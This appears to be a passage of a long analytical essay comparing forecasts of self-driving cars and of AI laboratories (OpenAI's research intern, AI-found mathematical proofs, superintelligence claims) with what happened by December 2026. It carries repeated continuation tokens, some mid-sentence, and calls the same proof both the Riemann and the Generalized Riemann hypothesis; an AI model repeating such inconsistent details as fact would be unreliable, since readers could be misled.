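| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | A ride service, in cars without a steering wheel or pedals |
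| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | None |
| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, 2016 | "By 2021, we will see autonomous vehicles in operation across the country" | None |
| ERTRAC, a European road research council, 2017 | A chart with Level 3 on motorways around 2020, Level 4 there a few years later, and cars that drive anywhere from about 2030 | Type of road, and speeds up to 130 km/h |
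| Dan Ammann, president of General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Robotaxis "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019" | "If we continue on our current rate of change" |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Approval from regulators, which Musk expected in some places only |

These are different kinds of statement. Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said he was "committing" to the date. Ford announced an "intent", or target. Zimmer, Foxx and Musk made forecasts, and Foxx was forecasting other people's products. Ammann extrapolated from a trend. Only Ford and ERTRAC named an SAE level. ERTRAC's chart is the closest the car industry came to a shared roadmap, though it was meant to guide research and no carmaker had to follow it.

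Musk made such statements almost every year. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In July 2020 he thought Tesla would finish the basic functions of Level 5 that year, and in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if the software did not become safer than a human driver within the year. Each time, the predicted wait was about two years or less, which suggests that the dates had little to do with measured progress.

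### What happened to them

In the table below, a safety driver is an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. For promises that nobody has met yet, the delay ratios use 5 December 2026 as the end date.

| Promise | Stage at the deadline | What followed | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2017 | Demonstrated, with safety drivers | Driverless rides open to the public from October 2020 | 1.6 |
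| Nissan, 2020 | Level 2 motorway driving on sale in Japan | No Level 3 or 4 car on sale | At least 1.8 |
| Ford, 2021 | Demonstrated, with safety drivers | Its partner, Argo AI, closed in October 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| Lyft, 2021 | Demonstrated, with safety drivers | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | At least 2.0 |
| Foxx, 2021 | Offered in suburbs of Phoenix | Offered in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 | About 1.9 |
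| ERTRAC, Level 3 on motorways, about 2020 | Specified, in a United Nations regulation | Offered in Germany from May 2022, up to 60 km/h | 1.4, at less than half the speed |
| GM, 2019 | Demonstrated, with safety drivers | GM's subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides from June 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 | 2.2 |
| Tesla, 2020 | Level 2 only | About 1,300 robotaxis by December 2026 | At least 4.5 |

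Google has the best record among the companies, and the loose wording of its forecast makes that record look even better. In April 2017, four years and seven months after Brin spoke, its self-driving business, by then a separate company called Waymo, invited Phoenix residents to ride in its cars with safety drivers. If that counts as ordinary people experiencing the technology, his forecast came true early. Most listeners probably pictured an empty driver's seat, which took eight years.

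Lyft's forecast was also far too high. Zimmer expected self-driving cars to provide more than half of Lyft's rides. Lyft provided about 830 million rides in 2024, and Waymo's half a million paid rides a week come to about 26 million a year, or about 3% of Lyft's total.

By late 2026 several of the most confident companies had left the field. Uber stopped its tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and in December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo stayed, and customers in Austin and Atlanta now order its cars through Uber's app, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that relays Bloomberg's count of the fleet.

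### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported at the end of October that it runs in 15 American cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles that month.

| Operator | Where | Vehicles | Use | Date of figures |
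|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | 15 US cities | About 4,000 | Over 500,000 paid rides a week | October and November 2026 |
| Tesla | Mostly Texas and Florida | Over 1,300 | 10 million miles in total, possibly including supervised ones | December 2026 |
| Zoox (Amazon) | Las Vegas and San Francisco | About 50 | Free rides at first | Late 2025 |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Mainly Chinese cities | Over 1,000 | 250,000 driverless rides a week | 2025 |
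| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen | About 1,000 | Paid driverless rides | Late 2025 |

The Zoox and Chinese figures are a year older than Waymo's and are probably too low now. Baidu reached 250,000 rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo did. Zoox could not charge for rides when it opened, because its vehicle has no steering wheel and US rules require an exemption before a company can sell rides in one.

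All these services are Level 4, so their operating conditions matter as much as the number of cities. Herger's list gives Waymo more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco and about 130 in Dallas. The twelve areas with a stated size total roughly 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of the United States. Waymo drives about 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 10,000, and driverless taxis are still far from wide use nationally.

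The conditions in which self-driving cars operate can also narrow. Waymo opened freeways to its customers in November 2025, stopped using them in the spring of 2026 and returned at the end of July. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it off the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo paused freeway rides in every city. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) traces the order to construction zones on Highway 101. Within days, Waymo also filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, and storms interrupted its Bay Area service.

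Waymo's target of a million paid rides a week in the United States is due this month. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February 2026 that the company would pass that number by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo announced 500,000 in March, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported, and on 17 November its spokesperson still said "over half a million". FutureSearch estimates current weekly rides at 550,000 to 700,000 and considers a million highly improbable. State data also suggest that Waymo will miss the target. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, only 8% above its April peak, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

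Tesla started its Robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee on board. By August 2026 its Austin cars appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla had counted 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In one week of October it drove more miles in Austin than Waymo, though Waymo drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

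On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not explain whether this included miles with a supervisor or tests before paid service began. The count of 1,300 vehicles comes from a tracking site that relies partly on volunteers. Even if the true number is twice that, Tesla has well under 1% of the million robotaxis that Musk forecast for 2020. The pay package that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 also includes a target of one million robotaxis.

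Private owners have received much less. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars. Mercedes began selling a Level 3 motorway system in Germany in 2022 and raised its top speed to 95 km/h in 2025, but left it out of the updated S-Class early in 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for trials in Beijing and Chongqing at up to 80 km/h. No one sells a car that its owner can use at Level 4. Tesla says the Cybercab, its two-seater without a steering wheel, may reach buyers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that those buyers would have no way to drive it.

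### Why a good demonstration misled

Many of the people who made these promises had been in a car that drove itself well. Andrej Karpathy, who later ran Tesla's computer vision team, has described a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. Google did not offer such rides to the public for another six years.

A flawless ride says very little about reliability. If a car fails once every m miles on average, and failures are independent of one another, the chance of getting through a trip of d miles without one is

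chance of a flawless trip = e^(−d/m)

Google reported to the California regulator that between September 2014 and November 2015 its safety drivers took over 341 times in about 424,000 miles, or once every 1,244 miles. At that rate, a car would finish a ten-mile demonstration without a takeover more than 99 times in 100. A car that needed a takeover every 100 miles would still do so about nine times in ten.

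Most of those takeovers did not prevent a crash. Google simulated each dangerous case and concluded that the car would have hit something 13 times, or about once every 33,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. The police figure omits many minor collisions, but the comparison suggests that the car, though good enough to impress visitors, still needed to improve perhaps tenfold to match people on ordinary crashes.

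Each tenfold improvement is also harder to check than the last. An engineer sees a fault that occurs every 100 miles several times a day, but she needs a fleet to see one that occurs every million miles. Waymo now drives 6 million miles a week, so it encounters a once-in-a-million-miles situation about six times a week, while a company with ten test cars might wait years for the first.

Companies can also choose the route for a demonstration. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the team had mapped the route in advance, and that the video was not meant to show what customers' cars could do at the time.

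### How many miles show that a car is safe

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Let r be the death rate per mile and n the number of miles. If deaths strike independently, then

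chance of no deaths in n miles = e^(−r × n)

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers could have a lucky run, so n has to be large enough that such luck would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives r × n = 3.0, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Dividing by the death rate gives

n = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to demonstrate its safety. That was more driving than any developer could plan for in 2016, so nobody could have proved the cars safe this way before the promised dates.

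A single death lengthens the test considerably.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show "no worse", at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The claim that a fleet is no worse than human drivers is also modest. To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo 28 years at its present pace.

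### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND distance, but not without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco caused a fatal crash when it ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind and was then killed by another car. With these deaths, Waymo would need at least 578 million miles by the table above.

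That verdict is harsh on Waymo, because its car did not cause either crash. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while this method counts every death in any crash involving a Waymo car against the company. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo has hardly driven. There have been too few deaths, and the comparison is too crude, to draw a conclusion yet.

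Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a test that counts them needs fewer miles. In the areas where Waymo drives, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles in which someone dies or is seriously injured. About 14 million miles without such a crash (3.0 ÷ 0.21) would therefore be enough for the same 95% test, a twentieth of the distance needed for deaths.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
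|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The top row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because the 95% confidence interval for three events extends to just under nine, less than a sixth of the human figure. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected. Its advantage was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected.

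The comparison group is drivers of passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the same kinds of road except freeways. Waymo's researchers took the human crash data from police records and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They raised the human figure for all injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but did not adjust the serious-injury figure. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

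The result could overstate Waymo's safety for several reasons. Waymo's staff did the analysis. A Waymo has no driver to injure, and in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles had no passenger either, so an identical crash hurts fewer people. The airbag figures largely avoid this problem, because a steering wheel airbag can open in an empty car. They show an 82% reduction, which is probably the safer number to quote. When Waymo cannot obtain a police report, it classes the severity as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes may omit one or two. Even if the count were six, Waymo's rate would still be about a tenth of the human rate.

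The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly accounted for this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, almost the same reductions as in the comparison with drivers in general.

None of this evidence covers the conditions that have recently caused trouble, and it doesn't apply to other companies. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, although it now serves 15 cities. A million unsupervised Tesla miles is too few to learn much from. Human drivers with the crash rate in Waymo's cities would average 0.2 serious crashes over that distance, so they would have none about four times in five. Even over ten million miles, they would have none about one time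 in eight.

### Why the cars came late

Rare situations account for a large part of the delay. In October 2023, for example, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, then pulled over as designed, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is the right response to nearly every crash. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because the regulator said the company had not given it a full account, and GM gave up the service a year later.

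Waymo has coped with rare situations partly by keeping people available. By Hubbard's figures, its remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Remote staff advise the car rather than steer it like a driver, but a service with no human help has not yet arrived. In the same data, reported collisions of any kind fell from 291 to 201 while Waymo drove 18% more miles.

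Some companies gave up because of cost, which may also limit the rest. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles earned no revenue. Waymo's 4,000 vehicles provide half a million rides a week, or about 18 a day each, so there is room to spread the cost over more rides. Investors still seem willing to wait, since Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. But cost does not explain why driverless rides did not begin until 2020, because money was plentiful in the years when most of these promises failed.

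Regulation clearly affects where self-driving cars operate now, but it explains the missed dates less well, though companies often blame it. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have few restrictions, and Mawakana said that expansion is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Arizona welcomed self-driving tests from 2015, and Uber, Waymo and others went there, yet Waymo opened driverless rides to the public only in 2020. If permission had been the only obstacle, Phoenix should have had them years earlier. Level 3 is the exception, because Japan and Germany both had to change their laws before anyone could sell it.

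Crashes and funding decided which companies survived. A crash ended Uber's self-driving ambitions, and a crash involving a Cruise car ended GM's. Argo had no such crash, but Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, closed it because he thought profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and expected a better return from driver assistance. Waymo had the same technical problems, but its owner could afford to lose money for 17 years. Reliability problems therefore seem to explain most of the delay, and funding seems to explain which companies were left when the technology became good enough.

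### Right about the technology, wrong about the dates?

Optimists reply that the forecasts were right in substance. In 2012 many people doubted that a computer would ever drive through a busy city alone. Millions of passengers have now been driven that way, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, and the service now expands to new cities within months. On this view the sceptics were wrong about the technology itself, while the companies were only a few years off on the date, as people are with most large projects.

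The reply is persuasive in Google's case. Google promised that ordinary people would ride in its cars within five years, and they did after eight. GM's forecast also came partly true, in 2022, before its service collapsed. Both took roughly twice as long as forecast, or somewhat less.

The other promises were wrong about more than the date, though they may all come true one day. Zimmer forecast the share of Lyft's rides that would be in self-driving cars, and that share is still tiny. Nissan promised cars that people could buy, but the technology reached the public as a taxi service. Musk said a software update would turn ordinary Teslas into robotaxis, and he expected a million of them. Tesla now runs its own fleet in a few cities and has built a new vehicle for it.

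The dates also mattered to people who acted on them. Ford and GM invested billions on a schedule. A city that planned its car parks around Zimmer's other forecast, that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025, would have planned badly.

Waymo has succeeded, but it has grown more slowly than it forecast. In March 2018 it announced that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for its service in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Production for Waymo began around 2020. In October 2026 Waymo had 4,000 vehicles, was providing a million trips a week, and planned to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

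## What AI laboratories said their systems would do, and what happened

AI laboratories have mostly promised abilities, such as novel insights or greater intelligence than any human's, and they rarely said what would count as success. This makes their forecasts harder to check than those of carmakers, who promised a product that anyone could look for on the street. But nearly all the statements below set a date no more than two years away, so most of those dates have passed or will pass within weeks.

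| Who and when | Statement | Kind | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Forecast | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Forecast | End of 2025 | Offered on time, with the effect on companies later |
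| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Forecast | September 2025 | Missed for software in general, disputed for Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast | Early 2027 | Open, with some of the abilities demonstrated |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Forecast, given as a warning | 2026 to 2030 | Open, with little sign of it so far |
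| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | Forecast | End of 2026 | Met, in mathematics |
| Musk, June 2025 | Digital superintelligence in 2025 or, failing that, "next year for sure" | Forecast | End of 2026 | Not reached, with 26 days left |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "quite capable AI research interns" | Target | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own account, and in use there |
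| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | Forecast | End of 2026 | Exceeded |
| Altman, November 2025 | OpenAI's revenue at a yearly rate "above $20 billion" | Forecast | End of 2025 | Met |

These statements are well known, which makes them a poor sample. Jessica Taylor, who writes as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong and grades the old ones. She found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress, but noted that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress.

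### Agents at work and 90% of the code

Altman made two claims about agents in his essay *Reflections*, and they had different outcomes. Companies did start selling agents in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser for the user, in January and its coding agent, Codex, in May.

Agents were slower to affect companies, even OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June 2026, all the agents in the research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. If agents had not yet changed work at the company that builds them, they had probably changed little at ordinary firms by the end of 2025. The programmer Willison (2026) likewise dates the rise of agent-based programming, at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else, to 2026. If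 June 2026 counts as the arrival date, the change took 17 months instead of the 12 Altman allowed, a delay ratio of 1.4. Altman had written only that it "may" happen.

Amodei made a more definite forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not specify whose code or how to measure it, and whether the forecast came true depends on both. Counting lines favours AI, because a program can generate millions of lines that nobody needs. jessicata therefore rejected that measure and graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense". One reader replied that Amodei had been talking about jobs and so probably meant economically useful code. Another linked to an analysis that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic.

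Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, saying the figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. On that account the forecast was about a month late, with a delay ratio of 1.2. But few listeners in March would have taken "the code" to mean only the code of an AI company and some of its customers. OpenAI's records are also evidence against the forecast in its broader sense, because its median researcher was barely using agents four months after the deadline, though researchers may have been copying code from chatbots instead.

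Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar but more carefully worded forecast in April 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects, not counting autocomplete, where a tool finishes a line that a person has started. The 18 months ended in October 2026, but the forecast could be checked only against Meta's records.

### The research intern

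OpenAI announced its research goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025, transcribed as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company planned to have AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a large amount of computing power, and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Sam Altman called the intern "plausible" and said OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably."

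This target was unusually candid, but neither of them explained how to judge whether a system had reached the level of an intern. Around the launch of GPT-5.5, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reported that Pachocki also promised big leaps ahead.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. It now defined an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled person for several days. OpenAI gave several kinds of evidence:

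- By mid-August the median researcher was using agents every day, at a cost of more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
- Agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown.
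- Researchers asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding help sessions.
- Agents succeeded at more of the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

Most of this measures how much OpenAI uses agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observed that the 3.1 figure shows how much work the company hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach still adds a full day to the total.

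Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI promised in October 2025 that the intern would speed up researchers, but its September 2026 definition only required the intern to be able to do certain tasks. OpenAI did not fully demonstrate either. It said its speed figures fitted a widespread impression inside the company, but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind them. The intern was supposed to handle tasks of a few days, but the longest ones OpenAI's text discusses took four to eight hours.

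Some of this criticism is too harsh. Interns need supervision by definition, so the interventions do not disqualify the system. OpenAI was also doing more than advertising. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki spent the same weekend warning about the dangers of faster progress and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such warnings can make a product sound powerful, but companies that only want to impress investors do not usually ask for regulation.

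### How often the interns finish the job

OpenAI published the next figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title. They separate tasks that agents finished alone from those where someone stepped in, a distinction the 3.1 figure could not show. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main figures.

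| Research task | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong, whereas serving code has to be fast and correct inside a large existing system.

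OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they stopped delegating tasks they expected the model to fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. They may equally have started delegating harder tasks, which would lower the rate, so the doubling could overstate or understate the improvement.

A rough calculation shows what the figures imply for tasks of a few days. Suppose that success falls by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Between the middle of the first range (three hours) and the middle of the second (six hours), the October rate fell from 46% to 35%, a factor of 0.76. Two more doublings lead to 24 working hours, or three days:

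0.35 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.20

On this estimate, agents would finish about 20% of three-day tasks without help, compared with about 4% using the March figures. The real rate may differ considerably, because a trend based on two points is unreliable and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Still, the estimate suggests that OpenAI's intern needed regular supervision on the longest tasks included in the company's own definition of an intern.

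An agent that usually fails can still save time. If p is the chance of success, H the hours a person would need and c the hours spent giving instructions and checking the result, then

hours saved per task = p × H − c

Delegating a three-hour task to an agent with a 46% chance of success saves time on average if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than about 1.4 hours. At a 25% chance, the limit falls to 45 minutes. Checking is the main difficulty, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

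Researchers nevertheless behaved as though the trade was worthwhile. By October median use had reached $2,400 a day, four times the August figure, though some of the rise came from a switch to more expensive models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Interviewees said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described Codex going beyond well-defined tasks and helping to produce key insights.

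The closest thing to an outside test of whether AI speeds up research is an October 2026 review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but there was no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's work on developing AI in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

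METR also tests models that anyone can buy, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Measuring a model's limit requires tasks that it sometimes fails, and long tasks of that kind are expensive to write and to time with human experts.

OpenAI had something like an intern on time. The time from the livestream to the announcement gives a delay ratio of 0.93 if the deadline was the end of September, and 1.02 if it was the beginning. Given the evidence from Anthropic, the intern had probably made OpenAI's research meaningfully faster by then, but OpenAI did not show that it had.

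### Novel insights and the mathematics of 2026

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman did not specify how new or important an insight had to be to fulfil his forecast. On a generous reading, the forecast had already come true, because Google DeepMind had announced a month earlier that its system AlphaEvolve could multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969.

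In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, more than 370 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

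That hit rate would be poor for an assistant, but failures matter less in mathematics, because a reader or a computer can check finished proofs and discard the bad ones. Some errors still got through. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, and further corrections followed later in the month. The three withdrawals do not change the verdict on Altman's forecast.

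On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

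Such a proof can still be worthless if, for example, the code proves a slightly different statement. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics described four checks. They confirmed that:

1. the library's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one;
2. the code compiles without errors, which dozens of people reproduced;
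3. the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
4. several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is correct. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own tests and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

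It is less clear whose insight the Riemann proof was. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, which began with an easier version of the problem, and that by his account Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from one prompt. The Riemann proof is a much greater achievement, but the October results are better evidence for Altman's forecast of systems that find insights, because they involved very little human guidance.

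Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof in full. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Someone who thinks an insight must be an idea people can grasp might want to wait for a readable account.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test in 2025. He wanted a system that could come up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis, not just prove an existing one, and he expected it in three to five years. The proof does not meet that standard, and the earliest date he gave is at least a year away.

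OpenAI's forecast was too cautious. In November 2025 the company expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts as significant, such a discovery came after ten months instead of 26, a delay ratio of about 0.4. The ratio matches that of stacked flash memory, which the chip roadmap also placed years too late. This finding applies to mathematics, where a computer can check a result within a day. A new drug or material needs laboratory work, which AI can shorten much less.

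### Superintelligence and "powerful AI"

Musk's forecasts were far off. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and in June 2025 he moved the date to 2026 at the latest. As with his forecasts for Tesla's robotaxis, each deadline was less than two years away when he set it. He defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything", so one ordinary task that people do better is enough to show that it hasn't arrived. Writing code that serves models is such a task, since OpenAI's agents finish only a quarter of those jobs alone and its engineers evidently finish the rest.

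Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. No test could confirm that a time horizon is literally infinite, but OpenAI's agents still fail about two-thirds of the time on research tasks of four to eight hours when they work without help.

In its advice to the White House on a national AI plan, Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that would match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason autonomously through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and interact with the physical world. One of jessicata's readers noted that this is a weaker claim than it seems, because doing in a few days what a laureate could do in a few days is far easier than making a discovery that took the laureate years.

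In mathematics, at least, AI systems seem close to the first ability and may have surpassed it. The third looks further off, if OpenAI's success rates are typical. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August also suggests this, because a company with a tireless Nobel-level system would presumably let it lead more. But Anthropic may be limiting Claude's role on purpose to keep people in control. "Early 2027" is a few months away, and there is no agreed test for "most disciplines", so Anthropic and its critics could easily reach opposite conclusions in the spring about whether the forecast came true.

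### Office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Later accounts often drop "entry-level", which makes the claim much larger. In June 2025 Altman said that many jobs would go away, without saying when, though he expected people to find new ones.

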